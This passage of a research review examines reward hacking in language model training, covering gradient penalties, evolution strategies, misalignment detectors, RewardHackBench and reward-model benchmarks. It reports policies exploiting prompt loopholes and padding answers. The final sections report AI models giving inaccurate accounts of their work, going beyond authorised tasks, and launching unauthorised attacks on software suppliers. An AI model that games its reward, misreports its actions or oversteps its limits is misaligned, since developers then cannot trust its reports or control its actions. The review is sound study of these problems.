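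### A loophole in the prompt

The gradient penalty did much worse in an independent test on a different kind of exploit. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 mathematics problems. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The researchers measured the true reward on 1,498 other problems with the loophole removed.

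| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The gradient penalty and SAM delayed the hacking, but after two passes the policies could no longer solve the problems without the loophole. After one pass, both methods had seemed to work fairly well.

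Deng and colleagues developed the projection method themselves. They first train the model briefly on correct examples without the loophole and find the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they then allow updates only along those directions. With one direction, the policy didn't fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, but with five or ten, it did after about 200. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the flatness methods, because the correct examples supply information about the intended task that the gradient of the proxy reward doesn't contain.

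Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary. They report no search over the strength of the gradient penalty or SAM, so stronger settings might have delayed the exploit longer. The study also doesn't test a larger scale, since its policy was the same size as the largest one in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. But the study does show that success against a small AI judge needn't carry over to every exploit.

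### Why a penalty may only delay an exploit

A simplified policy shows how the delay can arise. The policy gives either an honest answer or an exploit, and p is the probability of the exploit. A single weight φ controls the choice, so that the log-odds of the exploit are kφ. The exploit's proxy reward is higher by Δ. With a gradient penalty of strength γ, exact training moves φ at a speed proportional to

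Δk · p(1 − p) · [1 − γΔk² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)]

The part in square brackets is the effect of the penalty. If γΔk² is 5, it has these values:

| Share of answers that are exploits | Speed compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 1.36 |

While the exploit is rare, the penalty slows its spread, but once the exploit is common, the penalty speeds its spread up. The gradient is largest when the policy gives both answers equally often, so once most answers are exploits, the penalty pushes the policy further towards them.

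In this example, a stronger penalty stops the exploit from spreading once γΔk² exceeds about 10.4. At a value of 15, a policy that starts out almost entirely honest stops changing when about 9% of its answers are exploits. This resembles the experiments with the AI judge, in which the gradient penalty appeared to prevent hacking, while the weaker setting resembles Deng and colleagues' result. But the formula doesn't distinguish exploits from honest answers, so the penalty would slow the spread of a correct solution that the policy had only just begun to find in the same way.

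The penalty can separate exploits from real improvements only if exploits raise the reward more steeply than real improvements do. Suppose a policy can gain Δ through ten separate changes that each add Δ/10. If γΔk² is 5 for the whole gain, the penalty slows each change by at most 5%, compared with 48% for a single jump. Padding is a gradual exploit like this if a reward model gives slightly more reward for each extra sentence.

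Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues deliberately built such a gradual exploit into their rewards, or measured how sharp the existing exploits were compared with honest solutions. Neither study therefore tested the warning about flat but wrong maxima. The AlpacaFarm win rates might not reveal such a maximum even if a policy had reached it, because a judge biased towards longer answers would count the padding as an improvement.

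## Evolution strategies: training a population of perturbed models

Gradient regularisation uses the slope at one setting of the weights to steer training towards flat regions, whereas evolution strategies (ES) sample the region around that setting. They add random noise to a policy's weights many times, measure the reward each altered policy earns, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Such methods date from the 1970s. In 2017, OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* reported that a simple version rivalled standard reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated robots.

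In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (ICML 2026), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied ES to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They claim that ES is less susceptible to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

### The algorithm

Each iteration starts from the current weights θ. With a population of N policies, a noise scale σ and a step size α, it has four steps:

1. For each policy n from 1 to N, draw a random vector ε_n that contains one standard normal number for every weight.
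2. Set the weights to θ + σε_n, let this altered policy answer the training prompts, and record its reward R_n.
3. Convert each reward to a z-score, Z_n = (R_n − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of all N rewards.
4. Replace θ with θ + (α/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N).

In most of their experiments, Qiu and colleagues used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005.

Suppose four altered policies earn rewards of 20, 10, 6 and 4. Their z-scores are 1.62, 0, −0.65 and −0.97, so the update moves towards the policy that scored 20, gives no weight to the one that scored 10, and moves away from the other two. The LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* uses the same four rewards but scales them to add up to 1. This is a mistake because it would move the policy towards all four alterations, including the worst.

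During training, each altered policy always picks its most probable next token, so the rewards differ only because the weights differ. The computer has to run the policies but not calculate gradients, and it can regenerate each noise vector from its random seed instead of storing it. As a shortcut, the program restarts the random number generator at every layer, which makes the noise in different layers partly correlated. This made no significant difference to performance in preliminary tests.

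### The smoothed objective

Because the noise has a fixed size, the updates don't follow the gradient of the reward at θ. They follow the gradient of the altered policies' average reward:

J_σ(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over all draws of ε

To derive this, write z for the altered weights θ + σε. Their probability density is proportional to

e^(−‖z − θ‖² / (2σ²))

For a given z, the reward R(z) doesn't depend on θ, so θ affects the average only through the density. Differentiating the density with respect to θ multiplies it by (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The gradient is therefore

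∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · average of R(θ + σε) · ε

Step 4 estimates this average from N draws, and α absorbs the factor 1/σ. Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the expected direction, because the noise has mean zero. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation changes only the length of each step.

J_σ is the average-case objective from the work on test functions, under which a broad peak can beat a taller, narrower one. Near a smooth maximum, it is approximately

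J_σ(θ) ≈ R(θ) − ½σ² · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

where a positive curvature means that the reward bends downwards. ES therefore penalises sharpness without a separate penalty term.

Adding noise of 0.001 per weight moves a model a distance that grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, the distance is 0.001 · √7,600,000,000, or about 87. Along any one direction chosen in advance, however, the model typically moves only 0.001.

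ES can therefore miss a single sharp direction, as in the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions. By the formula above, smoothing lowers the average reward by 0.01 when the curvatures add up to 20,000. A curvature of 0.000003 in every direction would exceed that total, but a single sharp direction would need a curvature of 20,000 to reach it.

### Robust walking policies

The claim that ES finds robust solutions goes back to *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which compared ES with the finite-difference method. That method estimates the gradient at a single point by making tiny changes to the variables.

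Their first tests used landscapes with two variables. In one, the reward rose along a path that steadily narrowed. The finite-difference method followed it to the end, but ES with wide noise stopped early because too many of its altered points fell off the path. In another, several small peaks stood on the way to the highest region. ES with wide noise passed over them, while the finite-difference method and ES with very little noise both got stuck on the first.

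A third landscape had a broad peak with a small hole of zero reward at its centre. With wide noise, ES moved into the middle of the hole, since most of the altered points around it still earned high rewards. Developers deploy the policy at the centre, not the altered copies, so a high average reward doesn't guarantee that the deployed policy is any good.

Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They compared ten policies from each of three methods:

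- ES
- a genetic algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring networks and mutates them at random
- TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't perturb the weights at random

They chose policies with scores of about 6,000, then made 1,000 altered copies of each, using the same noise ES had used in training (0.02 per weight). They measured robustness as the median score of the altered copies divided by the original policy's score. ES policies were significantly more robust than the others (p < 0.01). Policies from the genetic algorithm were less robust even under the much smaller mutations used in their own training, so random changes to the weights don't produce robustness by themselves. TRPO policies came between those from ES and those from the genetic algorithm.

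The comparison matches the policies by score, so a higher reward can't explain the difference. But it measures robustness to the same noise that ES trained on, and the reward directly measured the walking task, with no separate true reward. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether robustness to changes in the weights also protects against other disturbances.

### Rewarding short answers

The evidence on reward hacking comes from an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was a simple rule:

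reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with both lengths in characters. They used only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with the answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". Any single character earns full marks on the first prompt, so the rule can't distinguish "8" from "#".

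They compared ES with GRPO at eleven KL penalty weights from 0 to 1. Each method generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations. They ran every setting four times and tested the policies on eight other short questions. The table gives the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where a response of the ideal length scores 1 and one 2,000 characters away from it scores 0. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

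| Training | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Reward hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, KL weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
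| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL weight was 0 or 0.01. The researchers saw no such outputs from ES, even though it had no KL penalty. ES also stayed closer to the original model at similar rewards, and its results varied much less between runs. The table leaves out policies that hacked the reward, so the figures for KL weights of 0 and 0.01 cover only the policies that didn't. This may be why the KL divergence is lower with a weight of 0 than with a weight of 0.0167.

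The LessWrong post, which discusses the September 2025 version of the paper, mentions a couple of examples of hacking under ES. The February 2026 version reports none, but the sample is small. ES had four runs at each of three noise settings, and twelve runs without hacking are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a hacking rate of up to 22% per run.

The ES policies had also not maximized the proxy reward. A reward of 0.919 means that the answers were on average about 160 characters from the ideal length. A policy that answered every test question with a single symbol would be within a few characters of that length and score above 0.99.

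Qiu and colleagues explain the result partly by smoothing. They argue that an exploit rarely has other high-scoring policies around it, so the average reward in its neighborhood is low, but they acknowledge that there is still no direct evidence for this. They also suggest that GRPO is more likely to find exploits because it samples each token at random. If a nonsense symbol appears by chance and earns a high reward, training reinforces it. Under ES, a nonsense answer can earn a reward only if the noise in the weights makes it the policy's most probable answer. This could protect ES from rare exploits even if nearby policies also scored highly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

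### Must an exploit be brittle?

Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether ES would reduce reward hacking. One argued that ES only estimates the gradient of the expected reward, so it should behave like reinforcement learning. That is nearly true when the noise is tiny, but larger noise smooths the objective. Another suggested that ES ends up in wider basins because random noise would rarely hit a narrow one. The sceptic mentioned earlier accepted that smoothing could favour wide basins, but still doubted that exploits are generally more brittle than honest solutions.

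The commenter who proposed wider basins also raised a possible counterexample, in which one of 1,000 altered policies exploits the reward and scores 100 while the other 999 score 1. The mean is 1.099 and the standard deviation is about 3.13, so the exploit's z-score is 31.6 and every other policy's is −0.03. Noise vectors with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so each policy's share of the update's squared length is proportional to its squared z-score, and the exploit's share is 99.9%.

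No z-score can be larger than this in a population of 1,000. The z-scores of N policies add up to zero, and their squares add up to N. If one of them is z, the other N − 1 add up to −z, and their squares add up to at least z²/(N − 1), which happens when they are all equal. So

z² + z²/(N − 1) ≤ N, which gives z ≤ √(N − 1)

The limit is 31.6 for 1,000 policies and 5.4 for 30, so normalisation restricts how far one extreme reward can move the policy. But a single outlier reaches the limit whenever all the other policies have the same score, however small its advantage, so the exploit would have the same weight if it scored 2 instead of 100.

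With α equal to half of σ, the update covers only 1.6% of the distance to the exploiting policy. The effect of later updates depends on the shape of the region where the exploit works. Suppose it works whenever the noise in one particular direction exceeds a threshold, as it does for 1 in 1,000 altered policies at first. Each update then tends to move the policy closer to the threshold, and after roughly 20 updates, half the altered policies exploit the reward. Smoothing doesn't prevent this because every policy beyond the threshold earns the high reward.

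If the exploit works only in a thin region of weight space, most altered policies miss it and the average reward stays lower. A large enough reward for the few that find it can still make up for this. If 4% of the altered policies score 100 and the rest score 1, the average is about 5, which is higher than the average of 1 in a region where none of them use the exploit and all score 1.

A population of 30 is less likely to include such a rare exploit, but training has many iterations. If 1 in 1,000 altered policies exploits the reward, about 3% of iterations include one, or about 30 in a run of 1,000. Qiu and colleagues report that some policies hacked the conciseness reward, but not how sensitive those policies' rewards were to noise in the weights.

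### Forgetting and variety

A policy can also lose abilities that the proxy reward doesn't measure. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which measures common-sense sentence completion. With ES, the Countdown score had almost stopped rising after 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

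The z-scores help to explain why the drift continues. Because their squares always add up to N, every update to a model with d weights has a length of about

α · √(d/N)

With the usual settings, this is about 3.5 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, no matter how much or how little the rewards differ. Once the reward stops rising, the updates follow the chance differences that remain, and the weights drift randomly. A random walk of 500 such steps would end about 79 from where it started. Qiu and colleagues found that, after Countdown training, the sizes of the weight changes in most models differed very little from those of a random walk.

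Flatness can make this worse. Where the proxy reward is flat, nothing stops the weights from drifting, even if other abilities depend on them. If the drift damages those abilities and the true reward depends on them, the true reward falls while the proxy reward stays high. This casts doubt on Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that models trained with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Their conference poster lists overcoming forgetting as a next step.

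Abdi and colleagues also found that GRPO achieved higher task accuracy than ES in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were small, but on Countdown with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES only 15.2%. For the same model and puzzle, Qiu and colleagues got 14.9% from GRPO at best and 16.8% from ES. GRPO's performance evidently depends heavily on its setup, so its hacking in the conciseness experiment might too.

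Later work from the laboratory that ran the conciseness experiment is more favourable to ES. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) counted the problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained or lost the ability to solve through training. Across three benchmarks, the ES version gained 84 and lost 24, while a publicly available version trained with reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. Among models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, those trained with ES were also more likely to give at least one correct answer in many attempts, though reinforcement learning usually did better on a single attempt.

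These results don't necessarily contradict the finding on forgetting, because the mathematics benchmarks resemble the training task and HellaSwag doesn't. Like the *Flat-RLVR* results, these results provide no evidence about exploitation, because the reward came from checking answers against the correct ones.

### Rankings that change with model size

The conciseness experiment used only one model size, and a comparison of other training algorithms suggests that size could matter. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take both images and text. Their reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response, so the policy could maximise it by refusing every request. They tested GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO, on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter model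 judged how many responses were hacks.

GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, and RLOO's stayed between 67% and 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, about the same as RLOO's, to 48.5% at the middle size and 45.5% at 8 billion, where it was the lowest of the three methods.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to how it normalises rewards within each group of responses. GRPO uses z-scores, as ES does, so the same limit applies. In a group of eight, no response can have a weight above √7, or about 2.6. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a response that contains the refusal phrase has a weight of 6 if the other seven don't contain it.

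The study didn't include ES, so it doesn't show where ES would rank or whether its apparent advantage over GRPO would hold at other sizes. The study's reward was also a fixed rule with an obvious loophole, like the one for short answers. A literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that trained a language model with ES against a learned reward model and tracked a separate gold score. A learned reward may contain more gradual errors, such as a bonus for length. Averaging over noise doesn't remove these errors, so a model trained with ES could learn to pad its answers, much as models trained with reinforcement learning do.

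## Practice: choosing among finished models by held-out tests

A developer can train several reward models or policies as usual and use a held-out test to decide which to keep. Unlike gradient penalties, ensembles and evolution strategies, this doesn't change how a policy trains. The test for a policy might be ratings from people who didn't label the training data, or a search of its answers for known tricks such as padding. The test for a reward model might be a set of answers written to fool it.

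### Rejecting a model and training against the test

In a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott argues that using a test to reject models differs in more than degree from using the same test as a training signal. His example is about misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose goals differ from what their developers intended, but the reasoning also applies to policies that exploit a reward model.

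Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to fool, because a tiny change to the weights of a failing misaligned model could make it pass.

If the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, gradient descent will probably make that tiny change. Almost every model then passes, but still only about 10% are aligned. If they instead train without the test, discard each model that fails and try another idea at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is because aligned models that pass make up 9% of all models (10% × 90%), and misaligned models that pass also make up 9% (90% × 10%).

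MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster announcing the sentence and the prize will mostly attract people who have looked up the translation. He accepts that the claim about training is a judgement, since nobody can be sure how a penalty would affect gradient descent. The claim about rejection follows from Bayes' rule if each new model is a fresh random draw.

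### What a pass is worth

Let π be the share of training runs that produce an exploitative policy, d the share of those that the test flags, and f the share of sound policies that it flags by mistake. Then

P(exploitative, given a pass) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The denominator is the chance that a run passes, so the average number of runs a developer needs to get one that passes is 1 divided by the denominator. The table uses d = 90% and f = 20%. Its last two columns add a second test that has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the first.

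| Exploitative runs | Exploitative after passing one test | Runs needed | Exploitative after passing two tests | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 1.4 | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 11% | 2.2 | 1.5% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 53% | 5.9 | 12% | 14 |
| 99% | 93% | 9.3 | 61% | 61 |

Each pass divides the odds that a policy is exploitative by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 8 here. Even odds become 1 to 8, but odds of 99 to 1 fall only to about 12 to 1. The odds after a pass therefore depend as much on the training recipe as on the test, and the share of exploitative runs is rarely known. As one estimate of that share, 29% of Banerjee and colleagues' 80 ordinary GPT-2 policies did worse than the reference model. At 29%, about 5% of passing runs would be exploitative.

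MacDermott's post suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one excellent detector. Independence is essential because adding a second test can otherwise make the results worse. If half of all runs are exploitative, and both tests miss exactly the same exploits but wrongly flag different sound policies, then 13.5% of the runs that pass both are exploitative, compared with 11% when one test is used alone.

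### When runs fail in the same way

A commenter on the post objects that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. The same is true of policies trained against one reward model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reward model has a flaw that every run will exploit, and otherwise every run is sound. If the first run to finish passes the test, the chance that it is exploitative is still only 11%. But if it fails, every other run is now more likely to be exploitative too. Exploitative policies fail the test 90% of the time and sound ones 20% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 4.5.

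| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing run is exploitative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 92% |

If the test's mistakes vary from run to run, a developer who keeps retraining will eventually pass whether or not the flaw exists. Half of the runs accepted this way are exploitative, so the test hasn't helped. A developer who stops after the first or second failure and replaces the reward model does much better.

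*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that every recorded failure should lower one's estimate of how often the training ideas work, and that developers should use a good test to find out which ideas to abandon instead of trying ideas from the same list until one passes.

### Keeping the highest scorer

MacDermott's calculation assumes that developers accept the first model above a threshold. He notes that in practice they usually look for the highest validation score they can get, and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. This can overfit the chosen model to the test, though he considers this a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

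Picking the top scorer can still be a serious problem when there are many candidates. Suppose again that half of all runs are exploitative and the test misses a tenth of those, or 5% of all runs. If the policies it misses also get the highest scores, the best of 10 candidates is exploitative 40% of the time and the best of 50 is exploitative 92% of the time. If the developer instead accepts the first candidate that passes, the chance that it is exploitative stays at 11%, however many are available. Even without such exploits, the optimiser's curse inflates the top score, so a developer who picks the top scorer needs a second held-out test to find out how good it is.

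### When it pays to train on the test

The reply also disputes MacDermott's advice never to train on the test. What matters is the odds that a model is sound after it passes, which are

odds before the test × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of exploitative models)

Training on the test usually makes the second factor smaller, but it may make the first one larger. In the example with even odds, a run that passes a held-out test has an 11% chance of being exploitative. Suppose training on the test cut the share of exploitative runs from 50% to 5% but made every policy pass. Passing would then carry no information, but the accepted policy would be exploitative only 5% of the time, and one run would be enough. If training on the test cut the share only to 30%, holding the test back would be better.

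How close models are in weight space doesn't determine which case applies. According to the reply, a small reward for passing the test changes little if the rest of the training objective strongly favours models that fail it. Timing may matter too, because a test that a finished model can easily fool may still steer a weaker model in the right direction early in training. Cost also matters, because few organisations would throw away many expensive runs.

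Much real development falls between the two uses. Developers run a test, find an exploit, and fix the reward that allowed it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this cycle as an open research question and expects it to leave behind the exploits that are harder to catch.

For example, suppose the test flags crude exploits, which 45% of runs use, and misses subtle ones, which 5% use. The developers change the reward so that crude exploits no longer earn a high reward. Half of the runs that would have used one become sound, and the other half find a subtle exploit instead. The share of exploitative runs falls from 50% to 27.5%. But the test now flags only sound policies, by mistake, so 32% of the runs that pass are exploitative. That is worse than accepting a run without testing it, and much worse than the 11% from keeping the original reward and discarding the runs that fail, so developers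 need a new test after changing the reward.

### RewardHackBench

Developers can also apply a held-out test before training any policy, by checking which reward models prefer bad answers that look good. For this purpose, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a sound answer and a "hacked" one with a deliberate flaw. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers are only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain a reward model's mistakes on these pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark of general instructions.

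The researchers tested eight open reward models on the 967 held-out pairs. They measured the gold-preference rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the sound answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Weakest of 13 subcategories | Type of flaw in that subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | False or unsupported authority |
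| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answer to a different question |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | False or unsupported authority |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished style over substance |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | False or unsupported authority |
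| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

The average score hides the failures that a policy would be most likely to exploit. GRM-Llama-3.2 has a higher average than RM-Mistral, but when an answer's only flaw is that it omits appropriate caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2 scores it above the unflawed answer in almost four out of five pairs. Training a policy against this model would strongly reward sounding certain. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict the resulting policies better than average scores do.

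Choosing by the weakest subcategory would favour the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model over the 8-billion-parameter one, which has the best average. But judging from the percentages, each model's weakest subcategory has fewer than 70 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap between the two scores could be due to chance.

Larger models do not always score higher either. The largest model scores lower than a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters, and the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 12 points. But these models also differ in their training data. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger of the two models scores 79.9% and the smaller scores 70.0%.

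The same paper uses part of the benchmark to repair the reward models. The researchers take pairs where the hacked answer scores higher than the sound one, find how the network's internal features differ between the two answers, and remove the part of the reward head that responds to this difference. The gold-preference rate rose by an average of 21.1 points on the targeted subcategories. Performance elsewhere mostly held up, although the best model's score on polished but flawed answers fell from 84.5% to 79.8%. The researchers measured the gain on pairs not used for the repair, but these had the same kinds of flaw, so a high score on those subcategories after the repair is weaker evidence that the model will resist other exploits.

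### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

RewardHackBench compares existing answers, but a policy under optimisation searches for new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that accuracy on existing answers doesn't guarantee good results on new ones, so whether a benchmark helps in practice has to be tested.

In the largest study, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most categories require picking the one correct answer among four. They then used each model to choose the best of 16 responses to problems in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. But choosing the best of 16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats.

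Benchmark scores were much less closely related to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of the reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they came from a different base model than the policy did, or had learned from different prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy a successful reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself. They report the best checkpoint from each policy's training, so their results wouldn't show whether a policy later collapsed.

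Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, did observe a collapse. They compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on three benchmarks, and the share of its correct choices where the reasoning missed the real difference between the answers. For example, a model might correctly prefer a kind reply to a cold one, but because the kind reply has bullet points.

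| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differ in accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each one. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained against RRM-32B became much worse. A developer who saw only the accuracies would have had no reason to choose Qwen3-14B.

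Across the reward models used in training, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policy, while the share of choices that were correct for the right reason correlated 0.92 to 0.96. However, there seem to have been only seven reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The new measure also failed to separate some similar models. Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for accuracy alone lowered its score on the new measure from 44.5% to 40.1% on HelpSteer3, but the resulting policy was slightly better (59.4 instead of 59.1 on average). Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them, so its errors could affect every score.

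*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, concludes that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking matters more. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), versions of one reward model with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one produced clearly better policies. A larger reward model from the same family may therefore be harder to exploit even when it scores no better on the benchmark.

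### Published decisions by developers

Some developers average their models instead of choosing one. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging the weights of reward models, and of policies, trained with different data or settings. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists weight-averaged reward models (WARM) among the model's sources of reward. These reports show that the method is practical at full scale, but they don't measure how much exploitation it prevents.

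The best-known rejection of a finished model is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and a tendency to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But Astra was less likely than its predecessor to become "lazy" when a task was difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so a test of persistence alone would have favoured it.

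In MacDermott's example, developers discard a failed model and start again. OpenAI instead planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If that training targets the failures the tests found, the same tests become less informative about the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes better performance on professional tasks and closer adherence to users' directions in documents, but gives no results for the tests GPT-6.1 failed.

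None of these accounts isolates the effect of selection on reward exploitation, because none compares the chosen model with rejected ones that scored equally well in training. In OpenAI's case, it isn't public whether the failures came from exploiting a reward.

The results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also show that the choice of test can determine which model a developer picks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. AISI tested the same tendency in simulations, and Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers.
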